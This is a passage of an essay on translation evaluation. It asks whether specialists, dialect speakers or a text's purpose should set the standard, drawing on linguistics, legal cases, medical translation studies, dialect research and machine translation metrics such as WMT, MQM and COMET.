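The linguist Noam Chomsky denies that there is a shared language of the kind this argument needs. In *Knowledge of Language* (1986) he argues that linguistics should study the system in an individual speaker's mind, which he calls an I-language. Everyday names for languages are too vague for science and depend heavily on politics. People call Chinese a single language, for example, although its dialects differ about as much as the Romance languages do. On this view, the doctor and the patient have slightly different I-languages, and calling the doctor's usage "correct" is a claim about social authority, not about a shared English that the patient has got wrong.

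An evaluator can accept all of this as a view about linguistics and still judge whether a translation will mislead its readers, because that requires only the observable fact that patients usually let doctors correct them. But Chomsky's objection does mean that specialists can no longer defend a usage merely by insisting that it is what the word really means. They have to give a reason for others to defer to them. Doctors have a good reason in the case of arthritis, because the treatment for an inflamed joint may do nothing for a painful thigh.

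Another objection is that many words have a lay sense which is not a failed attempt at the technical one. Baking soda is a salt to a chemist, but a cook who reads "add salt" and doesn't use baking soda has made no mistake, and won't change anything after a chemistry lesson. The arthritis patient did change his mind, so a practical way to tell the cases apart is to see whether the speaker accepts a specialist's correction. The objection is right, but it limits the argument more than it refutes it. Putnam and Burge give specialists authority over the words that other speakers leave to them, and cooks don't leave the meaning of "salt" in a recipe to chemists.

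Specialists also disagree among themselves. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters rate 100 translations by the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. The instructions tell patients what to do after they leave hospital. The two professions gave nearly identical average scores, between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5 on every measure. Only one translation scored low enough to need a second look, because one reviewer gave it a 3 for meaning for translating "concussion" as "conmoción cerebral". The adjudicators accepted the term because Spanish has several for this injury, including "concusión", and Carreras Tartak and colleagues attributed the dispute to regional vocabulary.

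When specialists disagree over two terms for concussion and both name the right injury, one specialist's objection isn't decisive, and the answer key may need to include both terms. Specialists should still be the ones to decide, because someone who doesn't know what a concussion is can't say whether a third term would also name the right injury.

### How courts choose between senses

Courts often have to decide whether a word has its specialist or its everyday sense, and they have to give reasons. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables under the Tariff Act of 1883, which put a 10 per cent duty on imported vegetables but none on ripe fruit. Edward Hedden, the collector of customs, had charged the Nix family the vegetable duty on tomatoes they brought to New York from the West Indies, and they sued to get it back.

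A botanist would have sided with the family, because a tomato is the part of the plant that holds the seeds. The family's lawyer read out dictionary definitions and asked two witnesses with long experience of selling fruit and vegetables whether "fruit" or "vegetable" had a special meaning in the trade. They answered, in substance, that neither did. The Court held that, without evidence of a special trade meaning, the words had to take their ordinary meaning. It granted that tomatoes are botanically fruit but ruled against the family, because people grow them in kitchen gardens and eat them with the main part of dinner rather than as dessert, which makes them vegetables in common speech.

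Botanists, traders and ordinary speakers each had a claim to set the standard. Botanists knew the most about tomatoes, but Congress was not writing for them. The tariff regulated traders' business, so their usage would have set the standard if it had differed from ordinary usage. It didn't, so ordinary speakers set the standard. The group that knows the most about a thing therefore has authority over the word for it only in texts that use the word as that group does. A Spanish version of the tariff would need a word such as "hortalizas", which covers tomatoes, and a botanist who marked it as an error would be applying the wrong standard.

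International law has a rule that sets a similar order of priority. Article 31(1) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires interpreters to begin with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's terms, in their context and in the light of its object and purpose. Under Article 31(4), a term has a special meaning if it is established that the parties intended one. Someone who claims that a word in a fishing treaty has a technical sense therefore has to show that the states intended that sense, not just that marine biologists use it.

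Under Article 33, if the parties have authenticated a treaty in two languages, both texts have equal authority unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that one prevails. Interpreters presume that the terms have the same meaning in each text. If the ordinary rules of interpretation leave a difference, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, considering the treaty's object and purpose. A translation into another language counts as authentic only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree.

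The International Court of Justice used this last rule in the *LaGrand* case (2001), between Germany and the United States, to decide whether states must obey its interim orders. The English text of the Court's Statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", which could be mere advice, while the French has "doivent être prises", or "must be taken". The Court concluded that the orders are binding, because the Statute exists so that the Court can settle disputes, and it couldn't do that if a state were free to destroy the rights at stake before the judgment. A rater comparing the two texts sentence by sentence might have marked "ought" as a minor error in translating "doivent", although legally neither text was the standard for the other.

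### Who should judge a medical leaflet

Physicians and patients both have a good claim to set the standard for judging the translation of a patient leaflet, because physicians know what its terms mean and patients have to act on it. Some translation theorists treat a text's purpose as the standard in its own right, and the leaflet's purpose is to get patients to do the right thing.

Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, assessed two translations of the same text by expert judgement and by readers' understanding. They took an easy-to-read English booklet on the treatment of myeloma, a blood cancer, and had it translated into Bengali twice, once by a professional and once by Google Translate with no human correction. In London they recruited 123 adults who preferred to receive medical information in Bengali or Sylheti,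 a related language whose speakers often read Bengali. Each participant received one translation at random and answered questions about it. The main outcome was whether they understood the booklet's explicit statement that the treatment doesn't cure myeloma but aims to prolong and improve life. Independent assessors, who did not know which translation was which, also marked both against the criteria for a professional diploma in translation.

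| | Machine translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors' mark out of 100 | 51 (fail) | 73 (pass) |
| Critical errors | 11 | 1 |
| Other accuracy problems | 19 | 4 |
| Readers who understood the aim of treatment | 10 of 61 (16%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |

One critical error turned a statement that the medicine would help kill as many myeloma cells as possible into an instruction for the patient to kill them. Yet readers of the machine translation understood the aim of treatment at least as often as the other readers did.

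That result doesn't prove the errors harmless. Few people in either group understood the aim, so the test had little chance of revealing a difference. One of its two questions asked whether the medicines could cure the disease completely, true or false. Only 39 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of the other answered correctly, when guessing would give about 50, although Hibbs and colleagues counted skipped questions as wrong. The study was also small. After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, the two groups had almost equal odds of understanding, with a ratio of 0.99, but the data were compatible with one group having anything from a third to three times the odds of the other. The participants were also healthy volunteers, who had less reason than patients to read closely.

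Neither measure would have been enough alone. Readers understood the two booklets to the same degree, although one of them tells patients to kill their own cancer cells. The assessors gave the professional version a passing mark, but 85 per cent of its readers missed its most important point. They may have missed it because of a problem in the English booklet or the written format, which no choice of raters for the translation would fix.

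In the second part of the study, 91 of the participants attended a simulated consultation with a doctor and an interpreter. Of the 46 given a consent form in English only, 16 understood that the treatment was not a cure, compared with 27 of the 45 whose form also had a professional Bengali translation between the lines. Hibbs and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because interpreters could read out ready-made translations of the specialist terms instead of improvising them. If so, the patients benefited from terms that they could not have chosen themselves.

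Physicians can also miss accurate terms that patients don't understand. A physician would probably approve "disnea", an accurate Spanish translation of "dyspnoea", but a patient may not know that it means shortness of breath. In Wu, Mackey and colleagues' *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), professional medical translators regarded unfamiliar jargon and unexplained acronyms as potentially harmful to patients. On that view, an exact term can count as an error in a patient leaflet even if it would be the best choice in a letter between doctors.

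A translation into plain words can also lose meaning. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, report a translation that told parents to call the doctor about "excessive sleeping" where the English had "lethargy". A paediatrician who calls a child lethargic usually means that the child is hard to rouse or barely responds. A parent who reads "excessive sleeping" understands every word and may still not call about a child who is awake but limp. Patients may well query the study's more obvious errors, such as a warning to expect "changes in poetry" instead of changes in sensation after surgery, but only someone who knows the medical sense of "lethargy" will notice what "excessive sleeping" leaves out.

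Martos and colleagues divided the judging much as Putnam would have expected. Professional translators scored 148 passages in each of four languages without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated them. When the translators were unsure whether an error mattered clinically, two paediatricians rescored it and settled any disagreement by discussion. This left the fluency of the Somali to the translators and uncertain clinical dangers, such as that of a misplaced feeding tube, to the paediatricians.

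This arrangement leaves out the patients. Their approval would be as weak a guide as the museum visitors' approval, since *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, reports that even imperfect interpreting often reassures patients. For a leaflet, a sensible procedure is to have translators and physicians check the meaning together, and then to test whether people like the intended patients know what to do after reading it.

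### How a competition scores terms

A company with thousands of documents can't assign a physician or a lawyer to every one, so it usually writes a glossary, a list of terms with the translations it wants, and checks whether the machine uses them. WMT runs a separate competition for this, called the terminology task. For the 2026 edition, WMT gave participants documents of about 2,000 words to translate. The English-to-Polish documents were on engineering or medicine, and the Spanish-to-Basque documents were only on engineering. A second track supplied sample translations instead of a glossary, and also included financial texts to translate from Chinese into English.

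Participants in the glossary track translate each text three times: with no glossary, with the proper one, and with a "random" one that lists ordinary words from the text, such as "entire". The random glossary shows whether any improvement comes from the specialist terms or just from extra hints. In the previous year's task, proper glossaries improved both the translation of terms and overall quality, and random ones helped less (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task*).

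One of WMT's two main scores for terms is the success rate, the percentage of terms that a system translates as the glossary prescribes. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a commercial translation model, gives a simple version for the 2025 data, in which a glossary entry succeeds if its source term occurs in the input and the prescribed translation occurs in the output. Matching is harder in Polish, because "wał rozrządu" (camshaft) becomes "wału rozrządu" or "wale rozrządu" depending on its grammatical role. Some scorers therefore reduce words to their dictionary forms first, and WMT planned a separate check on whether the terms fit the grammar around them.

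The other measure is consistency. WMT compares all the translations of a term within a text and calculates the percentage that differ from the most common one. If a system translates "camshaft" ten times and uses "wał rozrządu" for eight of them, the figure is 20 per cent. A system that used the same wrong word all ten times would be perfectly consistent. WMT also measures general quality with automatic metrics, and planned to treat a system as optimal if every system that beat it on quality or success rate did worse on the other measure.

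These measures can conflict with good writing. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), from one of the competing teams, discusses the phrase "both the boot lid and the trunk lid", which gives the British and American names for the same car part. The glossary has a single Polish term for both, so a translation that follows it reads "both the boot lid and the boot lid". A human editor would smooth this out, and the CometKiwi metric scored the smoothed version higher. The team leaves open how such sentences should be translated and scored. This case is extreme, but a milder form of the effect is common. In *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026), supplying a glossary raised the accuracy of terms on one test set from 78–80 per cent to 85–89 per cent, while a measure of variety in the translated terms fell for most systems, from 72–75 per cent to 67–69.

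*TermJudge* (2026) describes a metric meant to judge variation in terms instead of counting it. Its prompt contains instructions to label each use of a term in a French translation. Some labels are for variation with a purpose, such as changing register or avoiding repetition, and another is for "gratuitous divergence". The prompt also includes a warning that a system's earlier choices establish what is consistent but are "not proof of correct French".

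A success rate measures how often a system uses the glossary's translations, even where the glossary omits acceptable ones. If the entry for "concussion" listed only "conmoción cerebral", a system that wrote "concusión" would be marked wrong, although physicians use both. The dictionary for the 2025 finance texts allowed several translations of a term, which avoids this problem where its compilers knew of the alternatives.

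It therefore matters who the compilers are. The WMT26 organisers don't say on the task's web page who wrote the dictionaries or whether specialists checked them. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (Gebeşçe, Safa and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts validated the 10,157 pairs of terms in a similar competition for scientific texts in English and Turkish. A high success rate there is evidence that a system writes as those experts would. A buyer who doesn't know who compiled or checked a glossary can conclude from a high success rate only that the system follows instructions.

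## Dialects and the authority of their speakers

Doctors can set the standard for "arthritis" because patients let doctors correct their use of the word. Cubans don't let people in Madrid or Santiago correct their use of "guagua", and speakers of any dialect reject outside correction of most of what they say. On one view, a dialect's speakers are therefore the experts on what its sentences mean and what sounds right in it, so an outsider who contradicts them is mistaken, even one with a degree in the standard language.

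A dialect speaker's expertise covers only the dialect side of a translation, so evaluators can split the work. In *How effective is machine translation on low-resource code-switching?*, Nguyen, Bryant and colleagues (2023) tested English translations of conversations among Vietnamese immigrants in Australia. They used two evaluators who knew both languages. The native English speaker judged whether the English was natural and grammatical, and the native Vietnamese speaker judged whether it kept the meaning.

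### Regular grammar without official status

The view rests on a finding from sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies between social groups, that dialects have grammars as regular as those of standard languages. African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, has a form called habitual "be". In a 2019 blog post, *Testifying While Black*, the linguist Jones and the sociologist Kalbfeld explain that "he workin'" means that he is working, while "he be workin'" means that he usually is. The linguist John Baugh gave Built In, a technology site, a similar pair: "they happy" describes a passing state, and "they be happy" a lasting one.

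Someone who knows only standard English may hear the "be" in "he be workin'" as a mistake for "is" and accept "Está trabajando" as a good Spanish translation. But "Está trabajando" would normally mean that he is working at the moment. "Suele estar trabajando" keeps the original meaning, that he is usually working, and the difference matters if the sentence is part of an alibi.

"Tryna" causes similar trouble. *Black English for Lawyers*, a primer in the California Law Review, discusses the sentence "we was tryna break in, but I left before they did". An outsider who takes "tryna" to mean "trying to" reads this as a confession to attempted burglary. The speaker more likely meant that the group wanted to break in. A translator working into Spanish has to choose between "intentábamos entrar" ("we were trying to get in") and "queríamos entrar" ("we wanted to get in").

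Outsiders can also find a sentence ambiguous when the dialect's grammar makes it clear. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?* (2019) describes a federal appeals judge's 2007 dissent about an emergency call in which a woman said "he finna shoot me". "Finna", from "fixing to", means "about to". The judge, who had consulted Urban Dictionary, argued that nobody could tell whether the sentence was about the present or the past. But speakers of the dialect can leave out "is" but not "was", so it must be about the present.

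The standard variety owes its position to the schools that teach it, the examiners who test it, and the courts and publishers that write in it, not to better grammar. Standard Spanish requires two negatives in "No vino nadie" ("Nobody came"), yet English teachers often call a sentence such as "Don't nobody never say nothing to them" illogical on the grounds that its negatives should cancel out. A rater who marks "he be workin'" as an error in a text meant to be in African American English is applying the rules of a different variety.

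### Court reporters in Philadelphia

If dialects have their own grammars, a certificate in a language may not cover all of its dialects. In the journal article *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested this with court reporters, who transcribe what people say in court for the official record. Certifying bodies require either 95 or 98 per cent accuracy, and Pennsylvania requires 95. According to Vice, the tests cover speed, punctuation, spelling and legal and medical jargon, all in standard American English.

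Twenty-seven reporters took part, about a third of the official pool in Philadelphia's courts. Nine native speakers of African American English, from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City, had recorded 83 sentences drawn from real speech. The sentences contained habitual "be" and other features of the dialect's grammar. Each reporter heard a warning tone, then the same sentence twice, then ten seconds of silence. The reporters had to transcribe each sentence and paraphrase it in "classroom English".

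| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Words transcribed correctly | 82.9% |
| Sentences transcribed without any error | 59.5% |
| Transcriptions that changed who, what, when or where | 31% |
| Sentences paraphrased correctly | 33% |

None of the 27 transcribers reached 95 per cent accuracy, whether Jones and colleagues counted words or sentences. One transcribed "he don't be in that neighborhood", which means that he isn't usually there, as "We going to be in this neighborhood". Another heard "That cop partner been got transferred", where the stressed "been" means the transfer happened long ago, and wrote "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred". Some transcribed every word of a sentence correctly but still paraphrased it wrongly.

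The reporters' professional associations objected in a letter to their trade magazine, The JCR, titled *NCRA and PCRA respond to article on accuracy of transcription* (2019). They said that a reporter in court can interrupt a speaker or ask for an interpreter, and that paraphrasing is not part of the job. They are right that the paraphrases don't measure how well reporters do their work, but the paraphrases do measure understanding, which a translator needs. The chance to interrupt helps only reporters who realise they have misunderstood, and someone who wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood" would have no reason to ask. Many participants also said they felt discouraged from interrupting, and all said the recordings were clearer than what they usually hear in court.

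A more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues chose the sentences for their grammar. Testimony contains many sentences that are the same in both varieties, so reporters' average accuracy in court is probably higher. The 95 per cent threshold also comes from a different kind of test, so a direct comparison of the two varieties is more informative. Walker (2026) made that comparison in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality*, using private transcription services. Human transcribers and AI systems both made more mistakes on Black English than on standard American English, and the mistakes often changed the meaning in legally important ways.

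Jones and colleagues want certification to test African American English alongside mainstream English, rather than have courts bring in translators for the dialect's speakers. The same reasoning applies to the translation industry's certificates. A degree in English and Spanish is good evidence of competence in the varieties the course taught, but much weaker evidence of competence in the everyday speech of Havana or Philadelphia.

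### Swiss German and its many spellings

Automatic metrics have an additional difficulty with dialects because many, such as Swiss German, have no official spelling. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues, 2023) tests metrics on Swiss German. Two translators put 1,997 English sentences into their own dialects, those of the Bern and Zurich regions, to serve as references. Ten machine translation systems per dialect translated the same sentences, and native speakers scored the results without seeing the references.

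Aepli and colleagues then made a harder test from translations that raters had given a perfect 100. They took two perfect translations of the same sentence that differed in spelling, and altered the meaning of one to make a third:

- A: "Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige behandlet worde" (six members of staff have been treated for injuries)
- B: "Sächs Mitarbeiter sy wäg Verletzige behandlet worde" (the same)
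- C: "Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige beschtraft worde" (six members of staff were punished because of injuries)

A metric passes if its scores for A and B differ by less than the drop from the lower of those two scores to the score for C. A metric that gives A 80, B 70 and C 78 fails, because it takes off ten points for a harmless difference in spelling and only two for the change from treatment to punishment.

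The existing metrics passed between 12 and 31 per cent of the time. Aepli and colleagues put chance at 50 per cent, which seems too high. If the scores were random, C would come last a third of the time, and the wider gap would be the one above it in about half of those cases, so a metric would pass about 17 per cent of the time. The better neural metrics beat that figure, while chrF, which mostly counts shared sequences of letters, fell below it. Several metrics still ranked whole systems much as people did. The scores from COMET-22, a widely used neural metric, had a correlation of 0.90 with human scores in both dialects, so a developer who looked only at the rankings would have missed how badly it judged single sentences.

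Two changes to the training helped. First, Aepli and colleagues trained the underlying network on 500,000 Swiss German sentences from the web before training it on human scores. For a metric that uses references, this raised the pass rate from 22 to 32 per cent for Bern and from 23 to 35 per cent for Zurich, but made the metric somewhat less accurate on other languages. Second, they put random typing errors into 15 per cent of the words in the scored examples, so that the metric would learn to tolerate odd spellings. This raised the rates only to 24 and 29 per cent, and combining the two changes brought no further gain on this test. Examples of how Swiss people write therefore helped more than random errors did, which fits the view that a dialect's standard lies in its speakers' usage.

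Choosing raters was difficult because there are no professional translators for Swiss German. Aepli and colleagues recruited people who had done reliable work on similar projects, and relied on their own reports of which dialect they spoke natively. The raters were 23 to 30 years old and the translators 35 to 40, and Aepli and colleagues note that age affects how people speak.

### Checking for the right dialect

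Since 2023 researchers have put more effort into a different failure, in which systems asked for a dialect produce the standard language instead. Metrics that count overlaps can give this a high score. *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* (2025) cites an experiment in which a program that only copied out standard Korean scored well for translating into the Jeju island dialect. Arabic has a similar problem, because people speak regional dialects but do most formal writing in Modern Standard Arabic. In *Context-Aware Dialectal Arabic Machine Translation with Interactive Region and Register Selection* (2026), the systems with better overlap scores tended to fall back on the standard whatever dialect they were asked for. However, a language model judged the dialect in that study, and the paper leaves a full evaluation by native speakers to later work.

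One remedy is to score the dialect separately. *Maastricht University at AMIYA* (2026) describes ADI2, a measure that multiplies a score for how dialectal a text is by a score for how strongly a classifier assigns it to the requested dialect. If a text scores 0.9 on the first and only 0.1 for Egyptian on the second, its ADI2 score for Egyptian is 0.09. The measure ignores accuracy, so a perfectly Egyptian sentence with the wrong meaning could still score well. In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026), human raters scored accuracy and "dialectness" separately. COMET's scores proved unsuitable for this purpose, though the comparison with human raters covered only 100 sentences.

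Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026) went further in *LQM* and rewrote the list of errors. They first had native speakers apply ordinary MQM categories to translations between English and seven Arabic dialects. The speakers put about 60 per cent of the 6,113 errors under "mistranslation", which had become a catch-all. The new scheme has one category for the wrong dialect and another, "standardization interference", for slipping into Modern Standard Arabic. These categories make the raters' standard explicit, because raters must decide which dialect is right before they can mark one as wrong. For spelling, Magdy and colleagues accept whatever native speakers recognise as normal in text messages and on social media.

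Each error carries a penalty of 1, 5 or 25 points, depending on its severity. The score is 100 × (1 − total penalty points ÷ words in the translation), with a minimum of 0. One major error in a ten-word sentence therefore gives 50, even if the only fault is a word from the wrong country. In translations into dialects, errors in the choice of variety or register made up from 40 per cent of all errors (Egyptian and Moroccan) to 82 per cent (Mauritanian). In translations from dialects into English, such errors never exceeded 2.4 per cent of the total, and most errors concerned meaning. An overlap metric correlated only weakly with the native speakers' scores, at 0.29.

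### Who speaks for a dialect

Giving authority to a dialect's speakers doesn't settle which speakers to ask or which texts should be in dialect. An Egyptian who jokes with friends in Egyptian Arabic will usually expect a contract in Modern Standard Arabic, and may find a dialect version comical. This expectation reflects a custom about contracts rather than a general deference to the standard. It doesn't give grammarians of the standard any authority over what sounds Egyptian when a client has asked for film dialogue in Egyptian Arabic.

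A formal text also doesn't have to be in the mainstream standard. In *What's in a name?*, Jones describes the linguist Arthur Spears's argument that African American English has a formal register, and gives Martin Luther King's speeches as an example. A translator who assumes that every dialect is casual would miss this option.

Speakers' preferences for the standard are harder to interpret when their dialect carries a stigma. In the Philadelphia study, Black court reporters often made a point of saying that they "don't speak like that". People who have heard all their lives that their speech is bad English may ask for the standard because they have come to believe it. But an evaluator who overruled them for that reason would take the decision away from the people whose authority the view defends. It seems better to show readers both versions and ask which they want for this kind of text.

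The same reporters show why ethnicity is a poor test of who speaks a dialect. The Black reporters, about a quarter of the group, paraphrased better than the others but did not transcribe significantly more accurately. Jones suggested to The Philadelphia Inquirer that some forms may not have occurred in these reporters' own communities. Place of birth is also a rough guide, because dialects change gradually. Swiss German differs slightly from one village to the next, with no line where Bern's dialect stops and Zurich's begins. Aepli and colleagues therefore relied on self-identification, which they acknowledge controls for differences only to a degree.

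Some cases are clear, however, even though the boundaries between dialects are blurred. Someone who grew up in the city of Zurich can judge Zurich German, even if nobody can say whether a person from a village halfway to Bern could. An evaluator can record raters' ages and where they grew up, then check whether scores differ by either. A short comprehension test would also help, such as asking candidates whether "he be workin'" means that he is at work now. The answers to that test must come from a few speakers whom everyone accepts, but for most dialects such people are easy to find.

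It can be hard to find enough native speakers of a dialect to judge translations. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), three native speakers judged 200 translations between Bengali and Sylheti. Magdy and colleagues left Jordanian and Yemeni Arabic out of their tests of translation into dialect because they couldn't recruit enough qualified native speakers. *Vuyko Mistral* (2025), on the Hutsul dialect of Ukrainian, used no human raters and relied mainly on scores from a language model.

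How much a panel's small size matters depends on what it is judging. Three speakers are probably enough to establish what habitual "be" means, because a speaker who didn't share that rule would keep misunderstanding their neighbours. They are too few to establish which of two slang words sounds dated, since that varies with age and district. People also differ on how serious an error is. Where two of Magdy and colleagues' annotators had marked overlapping errors, their agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) was 0.68 for the broad type of error but only 0.43 for its severity. A panel of three may therefore identify the errors in a dialect translation fairly well and still give an unreliable total score.

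Even a perfectly representative panel would leave out readers from elsewhere. A public notice in a local dialect that sounds natural in one valley may be hard to follow in the next. Romansh, a language of south-eastern Switzerland, has five regional varieties. In 1982 a linguist designed a common written form, Rumantsch Grischun, which officials often use. It lets an authority address all Romansh readers with one text, which helps because a small language community can't easily pay for five versions of every form.

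This is a good reason to write some texts in a common variety, but it doesn't make users of that variety competent to judge the others. *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark* (2025) supplies separate reference translations for Rumantsch Grischun and each of the five regional varieties. Hardly anyone grew up speaking Rumantsch Grischun, so its published dictionaries and grammar rules have to determine what is correct in it. But only the people in a particular valley can show whether they understand a notice written in it.

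## The purpose of the translation as the standard

A canton that needs to reach every Romansh reader has good reason to use Rumantsch Grischun, while a village that wants its residents to come to a meeting has good reason to use the local variety. The two notices serve different purposes, so neither is the better translation in general. Some translation theorists conclude that a translation should be judged by its purpose, and that an evaluator must therefore first know what somebody wanted it for.

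### From equivalent effect to purpose

The American linguist Eugene Nida, who advised Bible translators, partly accepted purpose as the standard. In *Toward a Science of Translating* (1964) he distinguished two aims. Translators who aim at formal equivalence keep as close as they can to the form and content of the original, and explain anything strange in notes. Those who aim at dynamic equivalence try to make new readers respond to the text much as its first readers did. In Romans 16:16, Paul tells the Christians of Rome to greet one another with a holy kiss. A formally equivalent translation keeps the kiss. Nida's example of dynamic equivalence was J. B. Phillips's modern English version, which replaces it with a hearty handshake. Five years later, Nida and Charles Taber wrote that one must answer "Is this a correct translation?" by asking "For whom?"

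Dynamic equivalence still takes its target from the original, because the translator has to reproduce the original's effect. The German scholars Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer dropped that condition in their 1984 book on the foundations of a general theory of translation. Vermeer called the purpose of a translation its skopos, from the Greek for "aim", and skopos theory ranks three rules in order of priority:

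1. The purpose determines how to translate.
2. The translation must make sense to its readers in their own situation.
3. The translation must be faithful to the source text, in whatever way and to whatever degree the purpose requires.

Jonathan Swift wrote *Gulliver's Travels* partly as a satire on the politics of his day. If a publisher orders a Spanish version for eight-year-olds, the translator will probably drop the satire and keep the giants. This is a loss by Nida's standard, because Swift's first readers recognised the politicians he was mocking. The translation succeeds by Vermeer's standard if the children can follow the story and enjoy it, though the same text would fail as a scholarly edition.

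Many translators find this too permissive. In *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues contrast two views of ethical translation. Peter Newmark thought that an ethical translator always conveys the precise meaning and form of the original. Justa Holz-Mänttäri, whose work is close to Vermeer's, thought that an ethical translator follows the client's instructions, even if that means changing the source text or using it only as inspiration.

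### Three texts and three words for a bus

Suppose a Cuban in an English novel set in Havana says "The bus is late". The Spanish translation has to make the speaker believable, so "guagua" is the best choice. The word means "baby" in Chile, but Chilean readers who know where the scene takes place will soon work out that it means a bus here. "Autobús" is clear but sounds a little bookish coming from this character. "Camión" is the worst choice, partly because some Cubans do travel in converted trucks, and readers may picture one.

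A timetable for all Spanish speakers has no character to portray, and its readers may be in a hurry, so the best word for "bus" is "autobús", which nearly everyone understands. "Camión", the Mexican word, probably comes second because Mexico has the most Spanish speakers, and "guagua" comes last.

A police transcript has a different purpose. Suppose officers in Texas interview a Mexican witness, who says "El camión venía tarde". A bilingual transcript gives the witness's own words in one column and an English translation in the next. Only "camión" is acceptable in the Spanish column, even though "autobús" would be clearer to more people, because Mexicans use "camión" for both buses and trucks, and the lawyers may later need to argue about which the witness saw. The English column should have "bus" or "truck", with a note if the recording doesn't make clear which one the witness meant.

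| Text | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel set in Havana | guagua | autobús | camión |
| Timetable for all Spanish speakers | autobús | camión | guagua |
| Transcript of the Mexican witness | camión | neither of the others is acceptable | |

A Cuban and a Chilean who scored "guagua" very differently might well agree on this table. If so, nobody had told them what the sentence was for, and they had disagreed about its purpose.

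### Telling the translator what the text is for

Clients normally give professional translators a document called a brief. According to Carpuat and colleagues, it covers the purpose of the translation, where it will appear, who will read it, and those readers' culture, education and variety of the language. Most people who paste a text into a translation app don't know that a translator would want any of this information.

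The instructions with each text at WMT26 were something like a short brief. WMT told participants that, besides formality and glossaries, these might cover file formats and informal style, such as reproducing a drawn-out "yuhuuuuuu". In the message *Questions about WMT26 General MT and MT Test Suites*, Kocmi (2026), one of the organisers, told participants that instructions might also forbid translating hashtags or reproducing errors in the source. An instruction not to reproduce errors would suit a company's website but ruin a police transcript. Kocmi also said that the human raters would see the same instructions, and WMT encouraged developers of automatic metrics to use them too.

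*IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that conventional metrics give little indication of whether a translation followed its instructions. For example, a metric that is not given the instruction "use an informal tone" cannot penalise a formal translation for ignoring it.

WMT's version of purpose is much narrower than Vermeer's. One participant asked whether an instruction might require turning a film review into a ranked list of recommendations. Kocmi replied that it would not, because the task tests only translation. Vermeer would not have objected to such a commission.

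### Why one score cannot serve every purpose

Even with a brief, a developer has to decide how much adequacy to give up for fluency. A poor system can improve both at once by fixing its grammar and its mistranslations, but the best systems have less room to do this. The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" means "My teacher is nice" and specifies that the teacher is a woman. The natural English translation leaves out her sex, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate a mathematical argument that adequacy and fluency conflict in general.

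They measure accuracy by how well a system's translations match, on average, the meaning of the source or of a reference. They define naturalness for the system's whole output, which is perfectly natural if no critic could reliably tell it from a collection of texts that people originally wrote in the target language. A system that ignored its input and printed random sentences from that collection would be perfectly natural but useless for translation.

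The most accurate system possible would produce words and constructions in certain proportions. Its output would be perfectly natural only if those proportions exactly matched the ones in the collection. The people who wrote the collection weren't translating anything, so an exact match would be a remarkable coincidence. Without one, a system has to give up some accuracy to be perfectly natural.

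Flamich and colleagues then consider the best accuracy any system could reach at each minimum level of naturalness. Raising the minimum rules some systems out, so the best accuracy among those left can't rise. They also prove, for a broad class of measures, that the curve of best accuracy against naturalness bulges outwards. If a developer mixes two systems by choosing between them at random for each sentence, the mixture's accuracy is the average of the two and its naturalness is at least the average, so the curve can't dip below a straight line between any two of its points. Near either end of the curve, a small further gain in one quality therefore tends to bring a large loss in the other.

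The definition of naturalness is very demanding. English translations of Bavarian local news would mention Munich more often than English newspapers do, so a critic could tell the two apart even if every sentence were perfect. Flamich and colleagues let the evaluator choose the collection, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it. They also make no claim about single sentences, many of which have a translation that is both accurate and fluent.

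Human scores from WMT's 2024 competition fit the theory. Among weaker systems, adequacy and fluency rose together, while among the best, higher adequacy went with lower fluency. Part of that tradeoff is automatic, because if no system in a group beats another on both qualities, whichever is ahead on one must be behind on the other. The result for Unbabel, a translation company, is more persuasive. Its system did best on the automatic metrics, and Flamich and colleagues think the company had clearly tuned it for the metric COMET. Human raters found its adequacy strong but its fluency weaker, and judged other systems better overall.

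Flamich and colleagues suggest that legal and scientific texts call for more adequacy and literary ones for more natural language. A single score has already fixed the balance between the two, whatever the text is for. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, measured where common metrics put it. They split the MQM errors in five WMT test sets into adequacy errors and fluency errors and ranked the translation systems on each. The two rankings disagreed about 26 to 33 per cent of the pairs of systems. In those disputed pairs, a metric has to side with one or the other:

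| Source of the score | Disputed pairs in which it sided with adequacy |
|---|---|
| Human raters' total MQM score | 86% |
| CometKiwi 22 XXL | 78% |
| chrF | 71% |
| COMET-22 | 67% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% |
| Gemma 3, a language model that saw only the translation | 38% |

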